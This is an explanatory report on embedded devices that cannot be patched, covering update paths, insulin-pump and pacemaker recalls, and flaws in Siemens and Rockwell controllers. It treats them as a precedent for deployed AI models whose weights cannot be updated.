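# Unpatchable embedded devices as a precedent for AI models that cannot be updated

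## What makes a device unpatchable?

An embedded device is a product, such as a pacemaker, factory controller or home router, with a small computer inside it that does one job. The computer runs firmware, the software stored inside a device to operate its hardware. Like all software, firmware contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider take control of the device, read its data or stop it working. Laptops usually get updates that fix such mistakes, but many embedded devices never do. Manufacturers have sold large numbers of these devices with flaws that nobody could later repair, and the devices have often stayed in use for ten years or more. Some artificial intelligence models are now deployed under similar constraints, inside chips, disconnected machines and products that a regulator has approved in one exact form. The devices offer a precedent for what may happen to these models,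 though how good a precedent is an open question.

Security specialists call a flaw of this kind a vulnerability. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses the definition of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of software flaws. It defines a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The cause can be a programming error, a design decision, a bad setting or a change in the device's surroundings, so a device can become vulnerable while its own code stays the same.

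*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), from the US standards agency NIST, defines a patch as a change to installed software that corrects a problem or adds a capability. On a phone or laptop, a patch may change only one program. *Report from the Internet of Things Software Update (IoTSU) Workshop 2016* (Tschofenig and Farrell, 2017) explains that small devices usually take a whole new firmware image, which contains both the operating system and the applications.

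### The update path

The update path for a device has seven steps, which are finding a flaw, fixing it, and then approving, signing, delivering, installing and confirming the update. A device is unpatchable when this path breaks at any step, leaving a known flaw in the device in the field. Such a flaw might let anyone take over a pump in a small waterworks by sending its controller an overlong message that the firmware mishandles.

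Somebody has to notice the flaw and tell the maker. Often the finder is an outside researcher, who needs an address to write to. The security company Copper Horse has tracked for eight years whether makers of connected consumer products provide one, most recently in the IoT Security Foundation's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (2026). IoT Insider's *Security in IoT* reports that more than half provide no way to report a flaw, and that 136 of 491 makers (27.7%) both had a policy and said how soon they would acknowledge and resolve a report. A researcher who gets no answer about the pump can still publish the flaw. Publishing flaws pushed PC software companies to patch faster in the 1990s, but in *The Internet of Things Is Wildly Insecure* (2014), the security writer Bruce Schneier doubted that it would work as well on makers of embedded devices,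 because there are more devices and their sellers have less expertise.

Once the maker knows about the flaw, its engineers repair the source code, the text that programmers write, and then build it, or translate it into the binary instructions that the chip runs. They need the source, the tools and the time. Schneier described a router trade in which a chip company supplied a chip with a version of Linux, a second company built the router around it, and a third put its brand on the box. None of them was responsible for maintaining older models. Many components came as binary code without the source, so nobody could repair them. One survey he cited found software in home routers that was four to five years older than the routers themselves. Tools disappear as well. In Help Net Security's *Edge computing's biggest lie*, Piotr Buliński, technology chief of the device-management company Qbee,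 described fleets of devices whose original build environment no longer exists. Qbee has a commercial interest in the problem, but the problem is familiar. A small maker may also go out of business while its products are still in use. If the pump company went bankrupt in the controller's sixth year, nobody would be left to make the repair.

A repaired build then needs testing and, where lives depend on the product, often certification. Souppaya and Scarfone note that makers in highly regulated sectors may therefore require customers to delay patching, and that a customer who patches sooner may void the warranty and lose future support. An organisation that must use government-validated encryption software may find that the upgraded version has not yet been validated, and so has to choose between keeping a validated version with a known hole and installing a fix that lacks validation. Much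 of the cost of testing and certification stays the same however few devices remain in service. A maker with forty old pump controllers in service could face the same tests as one with forty thousand, and might reasonably decide not to pay for them.

The maker next signs the firmware with a secret key, and the device checks the signature with a matching public key that it already holds. Participants in Tschofenig and Farrell's workshop agreed that without some check of this kind, the update mechanism would be an ideal way in for an attacker. But the check also locks out everyone who lacks the key, including a well-meaning successor to a failed company, and keys and certificates age. Windows computers check their start-up software against certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011 and that began to expire in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows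 devices* (2026), a machine without the 2023 replacements still starts and takes ordinary updates, but it can no longer receive fixes for the earliest stage of start-up. Some machines need new firmware from the hardware maker before they can accept the new certificates, and the maker may offer that firmware only for models it still supports, so the end of the maker's support can also block Microsoft's start-up fixes.

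A device can receive updates even if it has no network connection. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021), a design from the body that writes the internet's technical standards, pairs each firmware image with a manifest, a protected description that the device reads first. The device uses the manifest to check whether the image suits its model, whether it is newer than the one already running and where to store it. Image and manifest can arrive over the internet, by short-range radio or on a USB stick. To repair an offline pump controller, though, a technician has to drive out to it, which takes an afternoon for one pump and may never happen for ten thousand on remote sites.

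To install the image, the device writes it to memory and usually restarts. A small program called the bootloader then checks the new image and starts it. If the power fails halfway, a device with room for two images can go back to the old one, but a device without a way to recover may stop working for good. Both this risk and the restart give owners a reason to wait. The waterworks, for example, may be unable to stop a pump because it has no second one. Souppaya and Scarfone count equipment that must run without interruption for long periods among their "unpatchable assets", even where a good patch exists. Buliński makes the same point about AI systems that monitor production lines or power grids, where a ten-minute restart leaves operators without monitoring. Other owners refuse updates because an earlier one took something away from them, as happened to users of HP printers in March 2016.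 Installation is impossible if the faulty code is in read-only memory, which the device cannot rewrite.

Last, somebody has to confirm that the new firmware is running. Moran's design includes a status tracker that shows the operator which devices have the update. A device that connects only now and then may not show up there for months, and Buliński warns that operators who leave monitoring out of the original software cannot see why an update failed. Resetting a device to its factory state or restoring an old backup can also undo a successful repair. Forgotten devices can last for years. Tschofenig and Farrell relate that, just before the workshop, researchers could still detect significant numbers of a faulty device first distributed 13 years earlier, in 2003.

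### Devices that cannot change and devices that never do

A flaw in read-only memory can be corrected only in later products, because the factory fixes that code in silicon. A device that goes unpatched because its maker is bankrupt, a certificate is missing or nobody dares to stop a pump could still physically run better code. The best-known example of the read-only problem is the iPhone, whose first instructions sit in read-only memory inside the processor. In 2019 a researcher released a way to exploit a flaw in those instructions on chips from the A5 to the A11, which covers the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion wrote for CERT/CC that only a device with a different chip guarantees immunity. *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the research firm Paradigm Shift published a comparable attack on the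 A12 and A13 chips in June 2026. Both attacks require the phone to be in the attacker's hands. Chips from the A14 on appear to be unaffected by the second attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*.

Designers make some code unchangeable for security. A device that checks signatures has to trust some piece of code without checking it, and if an attacker could rewrite that piece, every later check would be worthless. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a US non-profit's catalogue of threats to embedded devices, explains that the property that keeps attackers from altering the code also keeps the maker from replacing it or revoking a stolen key. Designers may also leave code fixed as a precaution against failed updates. Moran assumes that at least a minimal part of the bootloader will never change, since a failed update there could leave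 the device unable to start. Some chips have tiny fuses that can carry small corrections after manufacture, but MITRE's *CWE-1329*, which describes the general weakness of relying on a part that nobody can update, notes that these corrections are limited in size and number, and that some of the code that checks them can never be fixed. Most updatable devices therefore have a core that cannot be updated, and it matters how much of the device's behaviour that core decides.

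The two kinds of unpatchability differ in how much they cost to remedy and who pays. If the hardware rules out a change, every owner needs a new device, so the total cost grows with each unit sold, and MITRE warns that owners may be unable to afford a replacement. If the hardware allows a change, most of the expense is in developing one good repair, which then works for every unit in the field. The cost per device is low while a product is popular and high once only a few remain, which partly explains why makers abandon old models first.

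Who is to blame also depends on whether a device cannot be updated or could be but never is. A part that cannot change reflects a decision made before the sale. According to MITRE, designers usually leave out updates to save money, to reach the market sooner, or because they believe the component is stable. That decision can be judged by the circumstances at the time, and for a small block of start-up code it may well have been sensible. A device that could change but never does reflects many later decisions by many parties, who can each blame another. The brand blames the chip supplier, the supplier has moved on to its next chip, and the owner never heard that an update existed. Tschofenig and Farrell describe a device that attackers use against a stranger on the internet with no apparent harm to its owner, and they ask what reason the owner or the seller would then have to fix it.

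A rewritable device may become as fixed as one with its code in silicon if its maker closes and the signing key is lost. In other cases, it is hard to tell whether the limit is physical or commercial. Mitsubishi Electric released a corrected version of a factory controller but offered no way to update existing units to it, according to Dark Reading's *ICS Network Controllers Open to Remote Exploit, No Patches Available*. Knowing which kind of limit applies does little to help the owner of such a unit.

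### Fix and mitigation

An owner who cannot patch a device can still retire it or protect it. In the CERT/CC usage that Spring and colleagues follow, a fix either removes the vulnerable code or retires the vulnerable system, while a mitigation leaves the flaw in place and makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. For example, the waterworks could mitigate the flaw in its pump controller by putting the controller behind a firewall that discards overlong messages. This protection lasts only as long as the firewall does, and it works only against attacks that have to pass through the firewall. Souppaya and Scarfone use the word more loosely and count patching itself as one way to "mitigate" a risk. The narrower usage is better for unpatchable devices because it makes clear that the only fix left is to take them out of service. Any other measure is a mitigation, which someone has to keep maintaining.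 Souppaya and Scarfone advise owners to review such protections periodically, since a newly discovered flaw may call for different ones.

### Weights and frozen models

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, keeps very little of its behaviour in written instructions. It turns its input, such as an image or a sentence, into numbers and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sums. Large models have billions of weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. In training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. What the model has learned is spread across the weights, and usually no single weight corresponds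 to a single fact or habit. A frozen model is one whose weights do not change after it is deployed. It still gives different answers to different inputs and can use the information in them, but it learns nothing lasting from them.

Freezing a model does not by itself make it unpatchable. A company that runs a model in its own data centre can replace the weights, and every user gets the new model at once. On a device, weights are data in memory, and Moran's design can carry arbitrary data as well as firmware. Buliński reports that some operators already keep the model separate from the operating system so that they can replace it without a restart. But a model may also be built into a chip's wiring, run on a machine with no connection, or be part of a product approved in one exact form. Updating it then depends on the same late steps of the update path as updating the pump controller, and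 those steps can fail in the same ways.

The comparison is between a device with a known flaw that nobody can remove and a frozen model in the same position. It looks close for approval, signing, delivery and installation, but is much less certain for the two earliest links. An engineer who repairs the pump controller can find the faulty lines and change only those, but a model that gives dangerous advice or misreads a scan has no faulty line to find, and changing its weights may also alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

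## What happened when medical devices could not be fixed?

Problems with updating medical devices are unusually well documented, because regulators publish recalls and doctors publish case reports. In 2019 Medtronic could not correct the software in some of its insulin pumps, so patients had to change pumps. In 2017 Abbott released corrected firmware for its St. Jude pacemakers, but each patient had to visit a clinic and accept a small risk that the update would go wrong. By September 2019, about three quarters of the company's active heart implants still lacked the new firmware.

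### Insulin pumps that had to be replaced

An insulin pump is a small computer worn on the body that delivers insulin under the skin. Medtronic's MiniMed 508 and Paradigm pumps communicated by radio with the patient's glucose meter and other accessories. In June 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that a stranger nearby could connect to them too. That person could make the pump deliver too much insulin, which causes low blood sugar, or stop delivery, which leads to high blood sugar and a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood (FDA, *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks*, 2019). Medtronic could not update the pumps to remove the risk, so it recalled them and offered alternatives.

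The American Hospital Association (2019) estimated the number of US patients at 4,000. The true number may have been higher, since Health Data Management's *FDA issues cybersecurity warning about Medtronic insulin pumps* describes the 4,000 as patients already identified and adds that distributors were looking for more. For some Paradigm models, the warning covered only pumps with older software, such as version 2.4A or lower on the 523 and 723. Better software therefore existed for those models, but owners could not install it on the pumps they had. The same was true of the Mitsubishi Electric factory controller.

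The FDA told patients to keep the pump within their control, keep its serial number private, watch for alarms and cancel any dose they had not asked for until a replacement arrived. These mitigations depend on the patient staying alert, which is impossible during sleep. They also had to last for years. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm Model MMT522K Insulin Pump* (2020) covers a model with only 38 units on the US market. Medtronic wrote to customers in June 2019 and again in January 2023 with a list of precautions. The record still shows the recall as open, meaning some units have been neither corrected nor removed.

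Remote controls for the pumps had a similar flaw. MedTech Dive (2019) reported that the FDA had classified a recall of more than 1,100 MiniMed remote controls as Class I, its most serious category. The pump recall is Class II. Medtronic had distributed those remote controls from August 1999 until July 2018. Medtronic (2021) disclosed in December that the FDA had sent it a warning letter after inspecting the headquarters of its diabetes business over recalls that included a remote control for the same pumps. In the letter, the FDA criticised how the company assessed risks, handled complaints and carried out recalls.

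Changing pumps removed this flaw, but the next pump could have others. FDA's *Cybersecurity* page lists a September 2022 alert about Medtronic's newer MiniMed 600 series, whose communication protocol could let a nearby stranger gain access while the patient was pairing the pump with another component.

### Pacemakers that needed a clinic visit

A pacemaker sends electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly, and an implantable defibrillator can also deliver a shock to stop a dangerous rhythm. St. Jude Medical, which Abbott acquired in January 2017, made both kinds with a radio link to a bedside monitor called Merlin@home. In August 2016, the security company MedSec and the investment firm Muddy Waters disclosed flaws in this system as part of a plan to profit from a fall in St. Jude's share price, according to SecurityWeek's *St. Jude Medical Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers Over Security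 Vulnerabilities*. The FDA confirmed in January 2017 that an altered monitor could send commands to an implant, drain its battery or trigger inappropriate pacing and shocks.

*Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update* (Qian, Channels et al., 2022) reports that the company patched the monitors in January 2017 and that the patch is believed to have reached nearly all of those in active use. New firmware for the pacemakers followed in August 2017 and for the defibrillators in April 2018. Installing it took about three minutes, but a clinician had to do it in person. Two years after the first release, about 25% of implants had the new firmware. The maker and the security problem were the same, so most of the difference in uptake probably comes from the required visit and the fear of interfering with a working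 implant.

The pacemaker update was for 465,000 patients in the United States and, according to ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found*, another 280,000 in other countries. During installation, a pacemaker runs in a backup mode that paces the heart at 67 beats per minute, and a defibrillator cannot deliver shocks. Doctors received failure rates based on St. Jude's earlier firmware updates. CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reproduces these rates from the FDA's announcement. The last column of the table below applies each rate to all 465,000 US patients.

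| Possible malfunction | Rate in earlier updates | Expected cases if every US patient updated |
|---|---|---|
| Device reloads its old firmware after an incomplete update | 0.161% | about 750 |
| Device loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| Device loses diagnostic data | none reported | none |
| Device stops working completely | 0.003% | about 14 |

The FDA and Abbott advised against removing pacemakers just as a precaution. Doctors were to discuss the update with patients at their next regular visit and take extra care with those whose hearts depend on constant pacing. Pacemakers made from 28 August 2017 came with the corrected firmware, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

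The forecast proved roughly right. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) counted about 406,000 updates to pacemakers and defibrillators worldwide, with complications in 0.032% of them, or around 130 cases. Most involved discomfort from the backup pacing. A later count by Saxon and colleagues (2020), which Qian and colleagues cite, found that 9 of 220,500 updated pacemakers and 8 of 196,800 updated defibrillators had to be replaced because they got stuck in backup mode. That is about one in 24,500 for each type.

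### Was it reasonable to refuse the update?

Abbott and the FDA recommended the update for every eligible patient. Saxon and colleagues found that patients who depended on their pacemakers were less likely to have received it. They considered deferring the update justifiable, both for these patients and in general, because nobody had reported an attack on any of the devices.

The risk that an update will lead to replacement surgery is small and has been measured, at one in 24,500. On security grounds alone, the update is worthwhile only if the chance of comparable harm from an attack during the rest of the implant's life is larger, and no one could estimate that chance. Years without an attack are some evidence of safety, but they are weak evidence of what a person with a motive might do with a published flaw. A patient whose heart cannot keep going without pacing has the most to lose from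 both a failed update and an attacker who switches the pacing off.

Without a firmware update, the only fix would have been surgery. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* (2019) points out that 465,000 patients would have remained at risk while the company built new pacemakers and doctors implanted them. The FDA judged that the risks of surgery outweighed the benefit of removing the flaw. If the pacemakers had been unpatchable, most of these patients would probably have kept their flawed devices.

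Qian and colleagues describe a case where an implant needed updating for a reason unrelated to hackers. A 56-year-old woman was sitting on her couch when her St. Jude defibrillator gave her a painful shock, and two hours later it gave her another. Her bedside monitor had the 2017 patch, but her implant still had its old firmware. The monitor had connected and disconnected several times in a short period. The old firmware treated this as a possible attack and switched the implant to its backup mode as a defence.

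The backup mode replaced the settings her doctors had chosen. Her defibrillator had been programmed to look for dangerous rhythms starting at 160 beats per minute, but it now treated any rate above 146 as dangerous. A month earlier, she had a 14-hour episode of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that is usually not immediately dangerous. Her heart rate stayed above 150 for sustained periods during that episode. Most likely, the same rhythm returned and the implant shocked her for it. Qian and colleagues could not confirm this because the implant stores no heart recordings in backup mode.

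The company followed about 83,000 defibrillators from three model families through home monitors. This kind of reset occurred in 0.30% of them, and none of those had updated firmware. Resets were therefore about 70 times as common as replacements after an update. A reset is less serious than surgery, since a doctor can restore the settings, but it can cause shocks in the meantime. The figures come from Abbott, which recommends the update and employs one of the case report's authors. Even so, they weaken the argument for leaving a working device alone. The old firmware was stable only as long as the equipment around it worked as before, and the company had changed that equipment remotely. After the case, the clinic asked its other patients whose devices had old firmware to come in, and 61 of them had the update without an adverse reaction.

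Doctors could compare risks only because St. Jude had records from earlier updates to similar devices. The maker of a frozen AI model in a medical product would have no such records when it proposed its first change to the weights.

### Recalls in 2025

The Automated Impella Controller runs a small pump that supports a patient's circulation while the heart recovers. In October 2025 its maker Abiomed, part of Johnson & Johnson, told hospitals that someone with network or physical access could exploit flaws in the controller's operating system and perhaps stop the pump. FDA's *Alert* on the controller puts the recall in the most serious category, but hospitals kept every unit. Abiomed arranged to disconnect the controllers from hospital networks and asked hospitals to keep them in restricted areas while it worked on a software update. MedTech Dive reported that the devices also stayed on the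 market.

In American usage, a recall can be a correction made on site, so even a Class I recall may leave the devices in place. The insulin pump patients could switch to another model, but a hospital that gave up its Impella controllers would lose a treatment for people who might die without it, so continued use was probably safer. Disconnecting a device, which a later section discusses, protects it from attacks over the network but not from an attacker standing beside it.

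In January 2025 the FDA warned about security flaws in the CMS8000, a patient monitor from the Chinese company Contec that was also sold as the Epsimed MN-120. No patch was available at the time. The monitor displays vital signs such as temperature, heartbeat and blood pressure, and is used in hospitals and homes. It gives no treatment, so an attacker could hurt a patient only indirectly, such as by making it show a normal heartbeat when the real one was failing. A nurse who checked the patient as well as the screen might notice the problem in time to prevent injury.

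### Why the device outlives its software

An implant may stay in the body for about a decade. In *Long-term follow up of single-chamber atrial pacing*, the 20 patients who needed a new pacemaker generator received it after a median of 9.5 years. Hospital equipment can last longer, but the general-purpose software inside it is supported on the computer industry's schedule. Microsoft supported the standard editions of Windows 10 from 2015 to October 2025. If a hospital bought a scanner with that system in 2020 and used it for 15 years, the scanner would get no ordinary security fixes for its last ten years.

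Some of the software in medical devices comes from companies that the hospital has never heard of. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) describes a 2019 FDA alert about IPnet, a component that handles network traffic in many medical devices. Some devices still contained IPnet although its original vendor no longer supported it. Hardware can also be an obstacle to fixing a device. When Fresenius Kabi released new software for its Agilia infusion pumps in 2021, it found that about 1,200 pumps would need hardware changes.

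Approval adds delay, though people in the field disagree about how much. ITPro says that medical updates need the FDA's approval first, while *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* says that the agency considers security updates routine and often requires no further review. The need for review depends on the device and the change. The pacemaker firmware needed approval, and so did a later improvement to the update process. By November 2019, Abbott knew that a hardware condition in some defibrillators could leave them stuck in backup mode during an update. It had written software for the clinic's programming device to avoid the problem, but was still waiting for regulators to approve it.

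These causes explain why the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, defines a legacy device as a medical device that cannot be reasonably protected against current cybersecurity threats, regardless of its age. Even a new monitor may meet the definition if it has a flaw that no one can fix or contain.

The IMDRF's 2023 guidance divides a device's life into development, support, limited support and end of support. The maker's duties are heaviest at the start, when it has to design a device it can maintain and then supply patches. It also has to tell customers well in advance when support will shrink or stop. The hospital has to know which devices it owns, install patches and plan replacements. Once support ends, most of the responsibility for a device still in use passes to the hospital.

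This division depends on the customer having technical staff. The MiniMed pumps belonged to patients at home, who had to find the software version on a small screen and then protect the pump themselves. A device can miss an update even when there are professionals on both sides. The woman with the St. Jude defibrillator had frequent in-person checks, and her firmware could have been updated at any of them. The company could install only the monitor's patch by itself.

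The FDA also directs makers and hospitals to a MITRE report, *Next Steps Toward Managing Legacy Medical Device Cybersecurity Risks* (2023). The report recommended a pilot project to collect data on legacy devices, template agreements for sharing information between makers and hospitals, and research into modular designs, which would let a maker replace an ageing part without replacing the whole device. It also proposed that hospitals help one another, since small ones often have no security specialists. The pilot project is needed because so little has been measured, and the FDA has acknowledged that nobody knows how many legacy devices are in use. A US law that took effect in 2023, covered in a later section, sets security requirements for new devices, but most of the equipment that worries hospitals is older.

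### Many flaws, few recorded injuries

Companies that sell hospital security often fill this gap with percentages. In January 2022 one of them, Cynerio, reported that 53% of connected devices in hospitals had a known critical vulnerability, and the FBI later repeated the figure in a warning. Cynerio had counted devices at hospitals where its own product was installed, and it included connected equipment that is not medical. Such counts usually come from matching a device's model and software version against lists of published flaws. A match does not show that an attacker could reach the device, or that the flaw would affect treatment. Menon's figure of 94% means that 17 of the 18 security communications the FDA issued between June 2013 and January 2025 concerned high-severity flaws. It does not measure the share of devices that are vulnerable.

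Researchers have demonstrated many of these flaws on real devices. The FDA's cybersecurity page lists alerts that include the MiniMed, St. Jude and Contec cases, but the agency knows of no injury or death from a security incident and no device in clinical use that anyone has deliberately targeted. Abiomed also had no reports of attacks or harm when it recalled the Impella controllers.

Ordinary malfunctions in similar products have been linked to much more harm. *Medtronic Recalls Insulin Pumps After More Than 2,000 Injuries, One Death* (Brennan, 2020) reports that a dosing fault in the MiniMed 600 series led to a recall of 322,005 pumps in the United States. A battery-related fault in Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers was linked to more than 800 injuries and two deaths, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers*. In 2026,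 a fault was found in the Impella controller that could make it restart without warning, and the heart pump might then take up to 75 seconds to return to its previous level. By 27 April, Abiomed had reported two serious injuries and one death to the FDA.

The comparison is less reliable than it looks from the numbers. A malfunction recurs in the same model until somebody notices the pattern, while a single malicious overdose of insulin could be mistaken for a patient's error. Investigators may also find no evidence in the device, as happened with the defibrillator that kept no recordings in backup mode. The FDA's statement that it is "not aware" of injuries is therefore weaker than a finding that there were none. But hundreds of injuries from attacks would be hard to miss. The known injuries are a separate reason to want a working update path, since the Accolade pacemakers and Impella controllers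 both needed software updates to correct faults that had hurt patients without any attacker.

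## Why do industrial controllers stay vulnerable for decades?

A pacemaker's firmware can be updated in three minutes at a clinic, but updating an industrial controller may require stopping a factory or a waterworks first. CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* describes programmable logic controllers (PLCs) as computers that control and monitor industrial equipment. A PLC reads its sensors, runs a program, sets valves and motors accordingly, and repeats, usually many times a second. For example, if the water in a tank rises above a set level, the program switches off the pump that fills it.

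A PLC holds the maker's firmware and a project file, which contains the program for that particular plant. The owner's engineers use the maker's programming software on an ordinary computer to write this program and load it onto the PLC. An attacker who can load a new project file can therefore misuse the controller even if its firmware has no bugs.

### Why owners put off updates

A controller usually stops running its program while it installs new firmware, so the machinery has to stop too, or staff have to run it by hand. Many plants therefore wait for a planned shutdown. *Concluding OT:ICEFALL* (Wetzels and Hassanien, 2023), a report from the security company Forescout, describes the work required before installation. The company that built the machinery and the integrator that assembled the plant's systems have to test and approve the controller maker's patch. The owner then works out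 which other devices the update affects and backs up the old firmware, settings and program in case it goes wrong. A patch may combine security fixes with new functions, and other equipment may need upgrading to stay compatible. The resulting backlogs sometimes span years.

Makers also add delays. Forescout told most of the affected makers about the OT:ICEFALL flaws in March 2022 and published them that June. On average, the makers took 178 days from the first notice to publish an advisory, a public statement of what is wrong and what customers should do. Schneider Electric took 425 days for a line of power meters. The patch can come even later than the advisory. For one flaw in its M340 controllers, Schneider Electric released the patch 83 days afterward. If a plant's yearly maintenance shutdown fell during such a wait, the plant could have to run with the flaw for another twelve months.

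Less data exists on how long owners take to install a patch, because the firmware version of most controllers is visible only from inside the plant and owners have little reason to publish it. The remark about backlogs that span years is based on industry experience, not on a count of controllers.

### Two flaws in Siemens controllers

The remedy for a controller's flaw depends heavily on where the flaw is. Siemens could correct the more severe of two flaws in its widely used controllers with new software, but the other requires a new controller.

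The first problem to become public, in 2022, concerned encryption keys in the S7-1200 and S7-1500 controller families. Siemens had added encryption about ten years earlier to protect customers' programs and the traffic between the controllers and its programming software, TIA Portal. Ideally, each controller would have had its own key. According to the security company Claroty, industrial systems had no way to issue and manage individual keys at the time, largely because this would have created work for integrators and users. Siemens therefore built the same fixed keys into every controller in a product line.

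Claroty's researchers used an earlier flaw, which let them run their own code on a controller, to extract the private key from it. An attacker with the key and network access to a target controller or its traffic could recover the target's password and take full control of it remotely. The key's exposure scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

Siemens responded with new firmware and a new version of TIA Portal, V17, which protect each controller with its own password and use standard encrypted connections. Some models got no fix. For the others, owners had to update both the controllers and the matching projects in the programming software, which is much more work than installing one file. Siemens could not take the old key back from anyone who had extracted it, so a controller stays exposed for as long as it runs the old firmware.

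The second flaw is in the hardware of the S7-1500, which should check at start-up that its firmware comes from Siemens. Red Balloon Security's *Critical Architectural Vulnerabilities in Siemens SIMATIC S7-1500 Series*, disclosed in 2023, explains that the check depends on a security chip that an attacker can misuse to make altered firmware look genuine. Siemens listed more than 100 affected models. No firmware update can remove the flaw, because it is built into the circuits, so an owner who wants a fix has to buy a new unit. Siemens released new hardware versions of several models and was working on others.

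Siemens stresses that an attacker has to tamper physically with the product, and advises customers to let only trusted staff near it. The flaw's severity score is just 4.6. But Red Balloon argues that an attacker with physical access to a single device could prepare altered firmware that most S7-1500 models would accept, then install it on another controller by hand or remotely through a separate flaw.

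Both descriptions can be true, since an attacker could do the physical work on a unit they had bought. A remote attack would then require another flaw in the target that lets an outsider run code on it. Claroty had found such a flaw in the same product family, so a remote attack is realistic for controllers with old firmware. Red Balloon has some incentive to view the risk pessimistically because it developed a tool that checks these controllers for tampering.

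Altered firmware could also survive or block official updates without the owner noticing. A flaw with a low severity score may therefore undermine later fixes to the rest of the device if it is in a part that cannot be changed.

### A forever-day flaw at Rockwell

A forever-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that the maker will not or cannot fix in existing units. The name plays on "zero-day", a flaw that attackers know about before the maker has had time to fix it. The S7-1500 start-up flaw is one example, and Rockwell Automation's *CVE-2021-22681* (2021) describes another that attackers have since used.

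Rockwell's programming software uses a secret key to prove to a controller that it is genuine. Researchers from Claroty, Kaspersky and Soonchunhyang University in South Korea independently found that an outsider could discover this key. An attacker with network access to the controller could then impersonate Rockwell's software and change the controller's settings or program without a password. Rockwell gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and listed 18 affected lines of controllers.

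Like Siemens, Rockwell relied on a secret that many products shared, but Rockwell determined that no patch could solve the problem. Customers with certain newer models can turn on CIP Security, a protected form of communication that does not use the shared key, and some other customers can add a separate device that provides it. For many older models, the only measure specific to the product is a physical switch on the controller that blocks remote changes to the program when set to "run". An engineer then has to walk to the controller before every program change, so staff may be tempted to leave the switch in another position.

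Rockwell states that CIP Security remediates the flaw when customers deploy it properly, but its advisory still lists the flaw as uncorrected. In CERT/CC's terms, CIP Security is a mitigation, because the flawed key remains in the product and the protection depends on the customer's setup.

The flaw became public in February 2021, but attacks using it were not publicly known until March 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Rockwell Vulnerability Allowing Remote ICS Hacking Exploited in Attacks*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then gave federal agencies until 26 March to address it. Because there was no patch to install, agencies could only protect their controllers or stop using them.

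### Patches that led to new flaws

Forescout's OT:ICEFALL covered 61 flaws in more than 100 products from 13 makers. It concentrated on products that are "insecure by design", such as a device that sends passwords over the network unencrypted or accepts commands from anyone who can reach it. These devices work as their makers intended, so correcting one means redesigning how it communicates, and every program that connects to it may have to change as well.

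Wetzels and Hassanien found that security features in the affected products were often broken even though the products had some level of certification. They saw the same in earlier research on network software, where controllers and other equipment from Siemens, Schneider Electric, ABB and Rockwell had passed a communications security test but contained flaws that basic testing should have caught. At least two makers also held a certificate for secure development, but they had developed the products before they earned it and may have applied the certified practices only to later ones. If so, such a certificate is weak evidence that the old equipment most plants run is secure.

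Controllers can stay vulnerable because the fixes are flawed too. Emerson's ControlWave controllers originally accepted passwords sent in plain text. Emerson added a protected mode that was easy to break, then a second one that was also flawed. In one of these modes, the controller sent the user's computer a key for encrypting the password, so anyone listening to the exchange could read the key and decrypt the password. Emerson introduced the second mode without publishing an advisory, so customers had no warning that the first was unsafe, and outside researchers had no reason to examine the second. Schneider Electric also issued a patch that didn't fix the cause of a flaw, and Forescout later reported the remaining problem as a new flaw.

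Wetzels and Hassanien trace many incomplete patches to how makers test them. Researchers who report a flaw often include a working attack, and the maker may change the software only until that attack fails. Attackers can then still reach the same flaw another way or find it elsewhere in the product. Yokogawa had already twice fixed built-in passwords in one of its controllers when Forescout found another on the same interface.

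An incomplete patch can leave customers worse off than no patch. Attackers can compare the old and new software to see what the maker changed, which shows them where to look for anything it missed, while customers believe the problem is gone. Google's Project Zero, a team that studies flaws attackers exploited before a patch existed, found that 25% of those it observed in 2020, and 50% in 2022, were closely related to flaws already disclosed. These figures show that attackers find what incomplete patches leave behind, though they cover software in general and controllers may differ.

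A patch can also fail to reach the products that need it. In 2016, researchers first described a flaw in IPnet, a network component found in many medical devices, but the flaw had no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. When Forescout rediscovered it about five years later, it was still in infusion pumps, Rockwell controllers and Siemens gas turbines because their makers did not know they had anything to fix.

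Counting installed patches would therefore miss some flawed controllers, since a controller can have the latest firmware and still contain the original mistake. The repairs failed even though engineers could read the faulty code. A later section discusses how often repairs to neural networks fail in the same way.

### How attackers got into controllers

Old flaws matter less when attackers have easier ways in, as they often did in recent attacks on controllers. In November 2023 a group called CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, began attacking Unitronics controllers and went on to compromise at least 75 devices. *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023) explains that the controllers were reachable from the internet and still had their default passwords. An owner could have prevented the attack by changing the password.

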